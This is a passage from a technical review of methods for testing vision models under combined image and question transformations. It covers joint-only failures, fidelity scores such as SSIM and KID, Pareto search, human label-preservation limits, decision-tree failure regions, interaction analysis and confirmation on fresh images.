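Most of the failures seem genuine. When Wan and Wang reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, about 90% occurred again, while fewer than 1% of a matched group of correct answers turned into errors. They also reviewed 71 failures that were each the only reason a question counted as affected, and confirmed 57. If a similar share of such questions for Qwen2.5-VL were removed as unconfirmed, its share of affected questions would fall only from 29% to about 27%.

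### Which 25 tests to run first

Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests for each question. The table gives discovery for the two Qwen models.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering arrays, average of 64 | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80 | 80 |

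(Strongest-first does slightly better here than the 25 strongest tests did above because it skips duplicates, such as a question too short for the software to alter, and runs further tests in their place.)

The arrays beat random choice, but strongest-first beat even the best of the 64 arrays. The arrays treat the image change, its strength, the question change and its strength as four separate factors, which helps to explain this result. A 25-test array therefore includes blur with confused characters only once, at one of 16 combinations of strengths. In the "Black" and "Brown" example, the model fails at four of those 16, so an array has roughly a one-in-four chance of catching that failure. If the tester treats the 20 altered images as the values of one factor and the 20 altered questions as the values of another, covering all pairs requires all 400 tests. Anyone who reports "pairwise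 coverage" should therefore list the factors.

For the learned order, Wan and Wang counted how often the other three models failed each of the 400 joint tests on a separate set of images, and ran the tests with the most failures first. After ten tests, this order had found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. After 200 tests, the difference had almost disappeared.

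Collecting the results from the other three models to build such an order took about 330,000 to 350,000 queries, compared with about 12,000 to 13,000 to screen 300 questions on a new Qwen model and run the 25 joint tests. The method therefore suits a team that has already tested earlier models thoroughly and wants to check each new one quickly.

### What carries over to image classifiers

The percentages from M3-Test do not apply to combinations of image transformations, because each joint test pairs one change to the image with one change to the question. None of the image changes move pixels, as a rotation would. A rotation and a blur alter the same picture and can together remove the detail that identifies an object, whereas a typing error in the question can't make the object harder to see. We therefore can't learn from the study what share of photographs a classifier would get right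 when rotated and when darkened, but wrong when both changes are applied together. The study's models are also fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

The figures of 26% and 29% also describe the worst case for each question. Different questions can fail under different combinations, so these figures do not identify a failure mode. The most harmful pairing for both Qwen models was blur with neighbouring-key errors, which caused errors in only 4.0% and 2.4% of the cases where the model had passed the clean version and both single tests.

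The method of keeping records does carry over. For a classifier with three transformations at six levels each, running all 216 configurations on 1,000 images takes 216,000 classifications, or about 22 seconds at 10,000 a second. With the result for every image and configuration, the tester can calculate the discovery and residual failure of any smaller set of tests, then use the best set on later versions of the classifier. Occasional full runs would show whether that set still works, since a new version may fail on different configurations.

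When there are too many configurations to test them all, the tester has to divide the budget between configurations and images. Ruling out a failure mode takes a few hundred images for each important configuration. If none of 300 images is a joint-only failure under a configuration, the rate of such failures on similar images is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With four transformations at six levels, running the 171 configurations that have at most two active transformations on 300 images each takes 51,300 classifications. A pairwise array needs far fewer configurations, but if the tester runs each one on a single photograph, most pairs of levels will be tried on only one or two images, and a pass will be almost no evidence about how the classifier does on other images.

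## Is the model wrong, or is the image ruined?

When a classifier mislabels a dark, noisy photograph of a stop sign, the error counts against the classifier only if the photograph still shows a stop sign. One mild change rarely puts this in doubt, but several often do, because changes that are harmless separately can make an object unrecognizable when combined. Suppose a thin line on a sign is 40 brightness levels darker than its background. Halving the contrast leaves a difference of 20, which is still easy to see in a picture without noise. Adding random noise of about 20 levels to the original picture also leaves the line visible, because the line's contrast is twice the noise. But after both changes, the line differs from its background by no more than the noise, and a viewer may not find it.

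A search that rewards only lost accuracy, like Volpi and Murino's, tends to select ruined images. With four transformations at six levels each, 1,125 of the 1,296 configurations apply three or four changes at once. Excluding all of these would be too crude, because three changes at level 1 may damage an image less than one change at level 5. Arif and colleagues note in *TESTNAV* that images don't become steadily less like the originals as the number of changes grows.

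A transformation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged for a human viewer. Damaging the image can change the correct answer, but so can a transformation that leaves the image clear, such as turning a handwritten 6 upside down, which makes it a 9.

### Limiting the strength of each change

The easiest remedy is to set a range for each transformation in advance, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees. But the same setting affects different photographs differently. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a bright one.

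Standard severity levels don't solve this. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the five ImageNet-C levels visibly degrade an image, on a scale from an untouched picture to one with no visual information left. For the nine corruptions checked, the levels covered only 33% to 59% of that scale.

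Separate ranges also don't limit the combined damage, as the thin line shows. A tester could narrow every range when adding transformations, but would need some measure of the finished image to decide by how much.

### SSIM and KID

Input fidelity is a score of how closely transformed images resemble the originals. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images through small windows at the same positions in both. In the simplified form given in *Unifying Registration based Tracking* (2016), the score for a window is

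SSIM = (2·m₁·m₂ + C₁)(2·c + C₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + C₁)(v₁ + v₂ + C₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two windows, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and c is their covariance, which is high when both windows are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and an image's score is the average over its windows.

A window of fine stripes might have pixel values 50, 150, 50, 150. Halving the contrast gives 75, 125, 75, 125 and an SSIM of about 0.8. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives 150, 50, 150, 50 and an SSIM of about −1, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

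Small rotations cause the same problem. *Image Quality Assessment* (2020) reports a test on 779 distorted photographs that people had rated for quality. The rank correlation between SSIM and the ratings was 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.168 after a 3-degree rotation misaligned the originals and the distorted versions. CW-SSIM, a variant that *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) describes as designed to tolerate small rotations and shifts, reached only 0.312. DISTS, a score that compares the overall statistics of a neural network's responses to each image, stayed at 0.939.

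Even DISTS doesn't match what people notice. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) found that people begin to notice a rotation of a natural photograph at about 3.6 degrees. They also put six scores on a common scale and calculated the angle at which each would indicate a visible difference. On ImageNet photographs, this angle was about 0.15 degrees for SSIM and 0.11 for DISTS, and no more than about 0.22 for any of the six.

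A tester using SSIM with rotations can avoid most of the problem by rotating the original by the same angle before comparing the two images. SSIM then measures only the photometric damage, and the tester can set a separate limit on the angle.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed for judging image generators, compares two whole sets of images. A neural network turns each image into a list of d numbers, called its features. The similarity of two images with features f and g is

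k(f, g) = (f·g/d + 1)³

where f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries. Then

KID = average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets

If images resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, the terms cancel and KID is close to zero. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID on microscope images, warns that this formula can miss some differences between sets, so a low value doesn't prove that the sets match.

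KID doesn't compare images position by position, so it avoids SSIM's problem with shifted pixels. But it ignores which transformed image came from which original. If the software replaced every photograph with a different one from the same set, KID would be near zero, even though most of the labels would be wrong.

### Predicting KID from singles and pairs

In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues measured KID for all 1,296 configurations of four transformations on each of their four image tasks. They trained the same kind of random forest as before on only the configurations with one or two transformations, and used it to predict KID for the rest. The average error was near zero for CIFAR-10 and driving scenes, but about 0.1 for digits and traffic signs. A tester can use such predictions to skip configurations whose predicted KID is above a chosen limit.

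Choosing the limit is the hard part. Arif and colleagues looked at examples of driving scenes and suggest a KID limit of about 0.06 for them. One configuration with levels 1, 1, 3 and 5 has a KID of 0.044 and looks valid, while another with levels 1, 4, 5 and 0 has a KID of 0.088 and does not. Both sets of levels add up to 10, so a limit on total severity would not have separated them.

For CIFAR-10, no single KID limit separates the images that people can identify from those they can't. KID is 0.209 with one transformation at level 3 and 0.146 with all four at level 1, and in both configurations Arif and colleagues could identify some images but not others. They also found some images from configurations with a higher KID easier to identify than images from configurations with a lower one. This can happen because KID is calculated for a whole configuration, while legibility varies from image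 to image.

### Searching for lost accuracy and high fidelity

In *TESTNAV*, Arif and colleagues build fidelity into the search. They give each configuration two scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- Accuracy lost is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under the configuration, or zero if accuracy rises.
- Fidelity kept is the average SSIM between the transformed images and their originals, or KID with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

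They don't set a minimum fidelity. Instead they look for the Pareto front, which is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Here is an invented set of five:

| Configuration | Accuracy lost | Fidelity kept |
|---|---|---|
| A: slight brightening | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B: slight blur and slight noise | 0.20 | 0.85 |
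| C: strong noise | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| D: moderate blur and brightening | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| E: all four changes at full strength | 0.80 | 0.10 |

B dominates C because it lowers the classifier's accuracy more and keeps the images closer to the originals. None of A, B, D and E dominates another, so these four form the front.

The most harmful configuration is on the front unless another does equal harm at higher fidelity, so E is included even though its images may be unrecognisable. A is also included, although it hardly affects the classifier. The front excludes poor trade-offs like C, but the tester still has to decide which of the remaining images are good enough. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of the extreme points depends on the purpose of the test.

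TESTNAV searches for the front with NSGA-II, an established evolutionary algorithm:

1. Draw 110 random configurations and measure both scores for each on the whole test set.
2. Create up to 110 new configurations by mixing the levels of existing ones and changing some of them, rounding to whole levels.
3. Measure any configuration that is new, and reuse the stored scores of the rest.
4. Pool the old and new configurations and rank them. The front of the pool gets rank 1, the front of what remains after removing it gets rank 2, and so on.
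5. Keep the best 110. If only part of a rank fits, prefer configurations whose scores differ most from their neighbours' scores, which keeps the search from crowding into one part of the trade-off.
6. Return to step 2 until the search budget runs out.

The image experiment used CaiT-S36, a classifier that gets 86.7% of clean images right, and 10,000 validation images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The four transformations were speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at six levels including 0. Arif and colleagues also ran all 1,296 configurations to find the true front. It had 27 members with either fidelity score, but not the same mix:

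| Active changes | Configurations in the space | On the front with SSIM | On the front with KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 625 | 2 | 2 |

A tester who ran only single transformations and pairs would miss 6 of the 27 with SSIM and 16 with KID. The choice of score therefore strongly affects which combinations look like the most informative failures, but the experiment can't show which score agrees better with human viewers.

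Averaged over the search, TESTNAV had found 70% of the SSIM front, compared with 56% for a greedy search, 54% for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 51% for random order. With KID, it had found 69%, compared with 55% for the best alternative. Arif and colleagues chose TESTNAV's settings using these benchmarks and gave the genetic algorithm the same settings, so the comparison may slightly favour TESTNAV. They also tested one text task and two code-writing tasks, each with two fidelity scores, and a simpler search did better than TESTNAV in five of the six cases.

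Across all four benchmarks, TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times sooner than other methods that also found it. But it still had to test 36% to 89% of the space, or about 460 to 1,160 configurations. Testing in random order would take about 96% of the space on average to find all 27 members of an image front, so the saving ranges from substantial to slight. Testers also can't tell whether the front is complete until they have run every configuration.

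When Arif and colleagues removed fidelity from the objectives, the search found only 19% to 38% of the front on average, depending on the benchmark. This was worse than random order because the search concentrated on heavily damaged inputs. When they removed accuracy loss instead, the search found 61% to 77%, close to the full method. Much of the front therefore seems to lie among fairly well-preserved inputs.

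All four image transformations are photometric, so SSIM's sensitivity to rotation didn't affect the results. If a tester added rotation without first aligning the images, SSIM would give even slightly rotated photographs a low score, and many failures on legible images could drop off the front.

### Limits set by human viewers

Hu and colleagues based their limits on human recognition. Their rule is that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the classifier's either. About 2,000 people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. For each of eight transformations, the researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random strengths, and five people judged each version. No one saw the same photograph twice, because people who have seen the clean picture can recognise a damaged copy from memory.

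The researchers compared transformations by measuring visual change on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (no visual information left), using an automatic score called visual information fidelity. The limit for each transformation is the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original images. The researchers repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the transformations.

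| Transformation | Limit, ImageNet | Limit, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | |

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirement that accuracy should not fall at all within the limits of what people tolerated. The shortfalls were about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet-C corruption levels went beyond the human limits for brightness but stopped short of them for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost.

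The limits apply only to similar images and tasks. People stop recognizing a car under weaker transformations in a small CIFAR-10 picture, and telling a beagle from a similar breed would probably need stricter limits than spotting a car. People could probably tolerate stronger transformations if they had longer to look.

Shen and colleagues extended the method to 14 corruptions, 16 classes and 7,718 participants. For every corruption, human accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply after a turning point. Blur and noise that are each just short of that point may together push a photograph well past it. Neither study tested combinations, so we can't assume their limits apply to them. A tester could measure the visual change in the finished image, but the limit is 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random colour changes, and it is unclear which should apply to an image with both. The measure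 also doesn't work for geometric transformations.

Human checks have also shown how often an image can look fine but no longer fit its original label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied five tools that create test images, mostly by altering pixels or using image generators rather than by combining ordinary transformations. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looks unrealistic. They asked 220 people to label images that the tools had reported as classifier errors, with two people judging each image.

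Automatic checks of validity agreed with people 78% of the time. But among the valid pictures of house numbers, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. With one tool, people judged 90% of the house-number images valid, and only 9% of the valid ones had kept their label. For the other 91%, the classifier's reported "error" may have been the right answer. A fidelity score can easily miss this, because an image can be clear even when the digit has changed.

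### Deciding that a failure is the model's own

The most direct evidence that the model is wrong is that people who have not seen the originals correctly label the transformed images it misclassifies. Suppose a classifier's accuracy collapses when images are both rotated and darkened. The tester randomly draws 100 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly when clean but wrongly when transformed, and shows the transformed versions to several people. If most viewers give the correct label for 92 of the 100, then, allowing for sampling error, roughly 85–96% of all such errors are on legible images, and the failure is mainly due to the model. If most viewers give the correct label for only 30, most of the lost accuracy is due to ruined images, and the tester should reduce the rotation and darkening and measure again.

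Viewers need answer choices that match what they know. Few people know all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Riccio and Tonella offered four choices for those images: the expected class, the class the classifier had chosen, another real object, or no real object. The tester should also include some clean photographs, because a viewer who can't recognize a beagle in a clean photograph can't show whether rotating the image made it unrecognizable.

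A fidelity score is weaker evidence than human judgment, but it takes far less work and can narrow thousands of configurations down to the few worth showing to people. Fixed transformation ranges are weaker evidence still, unless someone has checked them on combined transformations.

When people can't identify the object in an image, the image may still contain enough information to do so. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people and 58 vision models on six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best human observers. A tester can therefore run a stronger classifier on the images that people couldn't identify. If it labels them well, the images still contain enough information, and the weaker classifier has room to improve. But the tester can't call the combination label-preserving, and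 should report the weaker classifier's errors on these images separately from its errors on images that people can identify.

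## How are thousands of failures reduced to a few stated conditions?

Even after setting aside the ruined images, a tester can be left with thousands of misclassified ones. With 1,000 images each tested under 216 configurations, an overall error rate of just over 13% means about 29,000 errors. A developer can't do much with a list that long, but can act on a statement such as "accuracy falls to 63% when photographs are rotated by more than 20 degrees and darkened to less than half their brightness".

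To reduce the failures to a few conditions, the tester finds the region where errors concentrate, removes the transformations that aren't needed to cause them, measures how much of the harm comes from combining the rest, and confirms the result on new images.

### Many failures, few failure modes

One weakness can cause many failures, so the number of failures is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. For example, a classifier that misreads a sign rotated by 25 degrees will often misread it at 25.1 degrees too.

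*See the Forest, not Trees* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2024) showed that a search can keep producing errors while finding hardly any new weaknesses. The researchers tested eight networks with 1,988 transformations each. Of these, 44 were familiar ones such as rotation, blur and artistic styles, and the other 1,944 were changes made by image generators, such as opening an animal's mouth. The researchers had checked beforehand that every transformation could make the network fail, so a thorough test should have found all 1,988 weaknesses. But the usual search methods kept returning to transformations that had already caused errors, and after 10,000 rounds they had still missed some of the 1,988 and were rarely finding new ones.

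The remedy was to always pick a transformation that had not yet caused an error. In most cases, the search then found all of them in an average of fewer than two rounds per transformation.

A search that drops rotation after its first error will not later try rotation with darkening, so a search for combinations should drop sets of transformations instead of single ones. The searches also applied new transformations to images they had already altered, and attributed each error to the latest transformation. An error attributed to darkening may therefore also depend on an earlier rotation.

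Counting errors can also distort retraining. When Yuan and colleagues retrained the networks on all the errors found, the average loss fell, but the loss rose for about 30% of the transformations, mainly those that had contributed few errors. For the most harmful transformation, the share of random applications that caused an error rose from 81% to 93%, averaged over the eight networks. When they instead gave every transformation equal weight in the retraining, this share fell to 62%.

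### Step 1: find the region

The following example is invented, and all four steps use its numbers. A classifier labels 97% of clean traffic-sign photographs correctly. The tester rotates 1,000 photographs clockwise by 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 degrees, multiplies their pixel values by 1, 0.85, 0.7, 0.55, 0.4 or 0.25, and blurs them at levels 0 to 5, then measures the classifier's accuracy for each of the 216 configurations.

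The tester then fits a decision tree to the 216 accuracies. The software tries every threshold for every transformation and keeps the one that makes the accuracies within the two groups most alike. It then does the same inside each group. Here it first splits the configurations at a rotation of 21 degrees. Accuracy averages 92% below that angle and 75% above it. It then splits the more strongly rotated group at a brightness factor of 0.475. Accuracy in that group averages 87% above that factor and 52% below it.

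The table shows the average accuracy and the number of configurations in each part of the grid.

| | Brightness factor 0.55 or more | Brightness factor 0.4 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of 18° or less | 94% (96) | 89% (48) |
| Rotation of 24° or more | 87% (48) | 52% (24) |

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures to judge such a region. The error rate is the share of results in the region that are wrong, here 48%. The error coverage is the share of all errors that fall in the region. The 24 configurations at the bottom right produce 11,520 of the 28,800 errors, so they cover 40% of the errors with 11% of the tests. Both measures matter because a region with a 90% error rate may be so small that fixing it would hardly help.

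The thresholds are less precise than they look. The tester ran no tests between 18 and 24 degrees, and the software set the limit halfway, at 21.

The tester also has to decide how large the tree may grow. A third split would divide the worst region by blur, with 58% accuracy at levels 0 to 2 and 46% at levels 3 to 5. If splitting continued until every configuration had its own group, the tree would reproduce all 216 accuracies without summarising them, and some splits would reflect only chance differences between configurations.

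In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) had to make this choice for a network that locates 27 points on a driver's face. The network outputs positions rather than labels, but the method carries over directly to classifiers. A simulator drew ten faces at up to 30 degrees of roll (tilting sideways), pitch (nodding) and yaw (turning). For each point, the researchers fitted a regression tree to 3,854 images from a search for large errors. The tree estimates the network's error, which is the distance between the predicted and true positions divided by the height or width of the face, whichever is larger. The company that built the network considers an error above 0.05 critical.

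Each final group had to contain at least 40 images, as a compromise between accuracy and readability. On average, the trees' predictions were off by 0.01 and the trees had 25.7 nodes (splits and final groups together). A tree of that size gives at least 13 rules, so the 27 trees give at least 350. An engineer can easily read one tree, but would have to start with the worst groups when working through all 27.

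These are some of the rules for one point near the mouth, all for the same simulated face:

| Pitch | Roll | Yaw | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18.4° | any | any | 0.04 |
| 18.4° or more | below −22.3° | below 17.1° | 0.26 |
| 18.4° or more | below −22.3° | 17.1° to 19° | 0.71 |
| 18.4° or more | below −22.3° | 19° or more | 0.36 |

The band with the largest error is less than two degrees wide. If the 3,854 images had been spread evenly over the faces and angles, it would contain fewer than one image on average. It has at least 40, so the search evidently concentrated there. A tree fitted to search results can therefore reflect where the search sampled as well as where the model fails. The tester should add configurations chosen at random or from a grid before trusting narrow limits.

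Rules can also be wrong about the cause of a failure. Ul Haq and colleagues took an image from the worst group and moved only the light, which changed the direction of the shadow on the face. This confirmed that the shadow had caused the large error. The tree's rules couldn't have included the shadow, because the tree's only inputs were the head angles and the choice of face.

A tester who has kept only the failures can't fit a useful tree, because features shared by all the failures may be just as common among the successes. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, give the example of a search that happens to produce only blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the output. Their method therefore also generates similar images that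 the network handles correctly, and learns rules from both groups. In tests on networks that classify head poses or locate points on a face, accuracy fell by up to 80% in the regions described by the rules.

### Step 2: remove each transformation in turn

In the invented example, the third split suggests that blur belongs in the rule. To check, the tester picks one configuration from the worst region and switches off one transformation at a time. It helps to decide beforehand what counts as failing, such as accuracy below 75%.

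| Configuration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rotation 24°, brightness 0.4, blur level 3 | 57 |
| Brightness 0.4, blur level 3 | 90 |
| Rotation 24°, blur level 3 | 88 |
| Rotation 24°, brightness 0.4 | 64 |
| Rotation 24° | 93 |
| Brightness 0.4 | 94 |
| Clean | 97 |

Without blur, accuracy is still only 64%, so the tester drops blur from the rule but notes that it makes the failure somewhat worse. Removing either of the other two transformations brings accuracy back above 90%, so both stay.

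Programmers use the same procedure to shrink bug reports. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) describes delta debugging, which developers first used to cut reports about the Mozilla browser down to the parts that caused a crash. The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one remaining part makes the failure disappear.

A failure can have more than one 1-minimal set. Suppose "stop sign" leads by 10 points, and rotation, darkening and blur each reduce the lead by 6, so any two of them cause an error. A tester who starts with all three and removes blur first will report rotation and darkening, while one who removes rotation first will report darkening and blur. Testing every pair finds all three sets, and a full grid already contains these results.

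The classifier made 160 errors in total across the clean, rotated and darkened runs, and 360 when the photographs were both rotated and darkened. At least 200 photographs therefore failed only when both transformations were applied.

Finally, the tester can refine the limits by running settings between the original levels. Suppose that at a brightness factor of 0.4, accuracy drops below 75% once the angle exceeds about 20 degrees, and that at 24 degrees, it drops below 75% once the brightness factor is under about 0.5. "More than 20 degrees and less than half the brightness" is then a fair description, and it is easier to remember than limits of 21 degrees and 0.475.

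### Step 3: measure main effects and interactions

Analysis of variance divides the differences between results into parts due to each factor and parts due to interactions between factors. A factor's main effect is the change it causes, averaged over the settings of the other factors. An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on another. For the four configurations without blur:

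rotation: (93 + 64)/2 − (97 + 94)/2 = −17 points
darkening: (94 + 64)/2 − (97 + 93)/2 = −16 points
interaction: (64 − 94) − (93 − 97) = −26 points

In other words, rotation costs 4 points at normal brightness and 30 points in the dark, a difference of 26.

The average of the four accuracies is 87, and their squared distances from it add up to 714. Rotation accounts for 289 of this (40%), darkening for 256 (36%) and their interaction for 169 (24%).

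Rotation alone lowers accuracy by only 4 points, but its main effect is 17 points, because the main effect is an average and half of it comes from dark images. A tester who looked only at the main effects would report two weaknesses, one to rotation and one to darkness, although the classifier handles each well on its own. The tester has to measure the interaction separately and should report the four accuracies with it.

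The analysis also assumes that, without an interaction, the losses in accuracy from each transformation add up. Here that gives an expected accuracy of 93 + 94 − 97 = 90%, almost the same as the independence baseline used earlier. The two baselines can differ widely when the losses are large. If a classifier is 100% accurate on clean images, 60% accurate under one transformation and 50% under another, adding the losses gives 10% for the combination, while assuming independence gives 30%. A report of an interaction should therefore state which baseline it uses.

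With more than two levels or many images, software usually reports an F statistic for each factor:

F = variance between the groups / variance within the groups

Each level of the factor is a group, and the variance between groups is weighted by the number of images in each. F is close to 1 if the factor makes no difference.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies this analysis to vision models using computer-generated images, in which every factor can be varied independently. Sarkar planted known weaknesses in two models and checked whether an audit could find them, then tested the audit on a faulty image generator.

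The model in the first experiment classifies simple shapes. In its training images, each kind of shape appeared only in its own horizontal part of the picture, and only 5 of 40 orientations occurred. An audit on 5,000 balanced images gave F = 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position, both statistically significant. It therefore found both planted weaknesses, but it also flagged size (5.8) and, barely, vertical position (1.5). Further training on images chosen to fix the planted weaknesses raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same number of images drawn at random from the full balanced range raised it to 82.4%, so the diagnosis was right but didn't lead to better training than random choice. (Such a balanced supply of images may not be available in practice.)

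The second experiment used a model that labels every pixel of a scene. Of the six factors, only the material of the objects had varied in its training images. Sarkar then retrained the model with a penalty for representing two images differently when they differed only in a chosen factor, such as the background. The table gives F before and after retraining.

| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
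| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Occlusion (objects partly hidden) | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |
| Object material | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The audit on 400 images flagged four of the five fixed factors but missed camera angle. The penalty reduced the model's sensitivity to the two factors it targeted, background and light direction, but F rose steeply for light intensity and camera angle. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network has limited capacity and relies on other irrelevant cues when it can no longer use the old ones. F for size also rose in the shape experiment, from 5.8 to 26.3.

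These increases may look worse than they are because F compares a factor's effect with the remaining variation, which shrinks as a model approaches perfection. The second model's score, which measures how well its predicted areas overlap the true ones, rose from 0.948 to 0.998 out of 1. With three equally common camera angles, even the worst must then have averaged at least about 0.994. Retraining can shift a model's weaknesses, so the audit should be repeated afterwards, but F alone doesn't show how much those weaknesses reduce accuracy.

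The third experiment compared two image generators. In the faulty one, choosing a "rough" or "sketchy" style also changed the object's size. F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Ordinary transformations can have the same problem. If a contrast change also darkens the picture, an analysis may attribute the harm from darkening to contrast.

Sarkar analysed one factor at a time and acknowledges that the study therefore measures no interactions. Sarkar also proposes a design that tests five on-off factors with only 8 of the 32 possible configurations, which would be a poor choice for studying combinations. It switches the fourth factor on whenever the first two are both on or both off. If the first two are rotation and darkening and the fourth is noise, the design can't distinguish the effect of noise from the interaction between rotation and darkening, so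 harmless noise could be blamed for failures that the interaction causes. Sarkar's claim that the design keeps main effects clear is true only if no two factors interact. The audits used the larger balanced sets, so this problem doesn't affect their results. Sixteen well-chosen configurations can separate all five main effects and all ten pair interactions, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

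### Step 4: confirm on new images

A tester who picks the worst of many measurements will usually pick one that was partly unlucky. Suppose 10,000 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the tester measures each on 1,000 images with independent errors. The standard error of each measurement is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points

The lowest of 10,000 such measurements is typically about 3.85 standard errors below the true value, or about 75%. The tester would report that this configuration lowers accuracy by five points, although all 10,000 are equally harmful. Its measured accuracy on 1,000 new images would probably be near 80%.

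In practice, testers apply every configuration to the same images. The errors are then correlated, since a photograph that is hard under one configuration tends to be hard under the others. This reduces the chance differences between configurations. If the correlation between measurements is 0.75, these differences are half as large, and the lowest measurement will typically be about 77.6%. But all the measurements can be too high or too low together, because the 1,000 images may happen to be unusually easy or hard. Testing on new images guards against both this shared error and the chance differences between configurations.

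The drop in the invented example is far too large to be due to chance, but the tester chose the transformations, the thresholds and the failing configuration using the same 1,000 photographs. So the tester takes 1,000 new photographs, rotates each by a random angle between 20 and 30 degrees and multiplies its pixel values by a random factor between 0.25 and 0.5. Accuracy is 63%, with a margin of about 3 points either way. It is 91% with only the rotation and 92% with only the darkening. The rule holds, including for settings that the original grid skipped. If the tester adjusts the limits because of these results, confirming the adjusted rule will require another new set of photographs.

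In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) studied a network that finds cars in images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They generated 950 images for each of four traffic scenarios, then used four methods to find rules describing when the network failed. The methods were based on decision trees or on a technique that builds rules around single examples. The researchers then generated 500 new images for each of the 16 resulting rules.

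The best rule described a particular car model less than 9 metres away, in a certain part of the road. It raised the error rate from 34.7% for the scenario as a whole to 87.2%. Of the 16 rules, 14 raised the error rate. The other two lowered it slightly, from 10.4% to 9.9% and from 38.3% to 36.5%, and without the new images they could have been mistaken for failure modes.

A confirmed rule can still be too narrow to be useful. One rule raised the error rate from 10.4% to 57.3%, but it required three particular car models in three particular positions, with limits on the colours of two of them. A developer would probably look for a broader rule before collecting new training images.

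### Grouping failures by what the images show

The four steps describe failures by the transformations the tester applied to the images. Other methods group failures by image content, which helps when nobody knows in advance which factors matter.

Singla and colleagues' method, Barlow, fits decision trees of at most three levels to visual features taken from a separate network. People then look at images that strongly show a feature to work out what it represents. An ImageNet classifier mislabelled 30.9% of the purses in its training images. Among purses that apparently lacked a visible buckle, the error rate was 41.8%, and this group accounted for 64% of the purse errors. These figures imply that the group made up about 47% of the purse images and that the rest had an error rate of about 21%.

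Newer work is often called slice discovery, where a slice is a group of images on which a model does badly. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers that first predict named properties of an image, such as "lake in the background", and then choose a label from those properties alone. This lets researchers trace an error to a wrongly predicted property or to a rare combination of correctly predicted properties.

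In one test, a network had to add two handwritten digits. In training, 90% of the pairs showing two ones were red. The method picked out the pairs of ones that weren't red, which the network read correctly but added wrongly. Such pairs were rare in training, although each digit was common. This resembles a joint-only failure, except that the parts are properties of the image rather than transformations. The method works only with classifiers built this way and needs a suitable list of properties.

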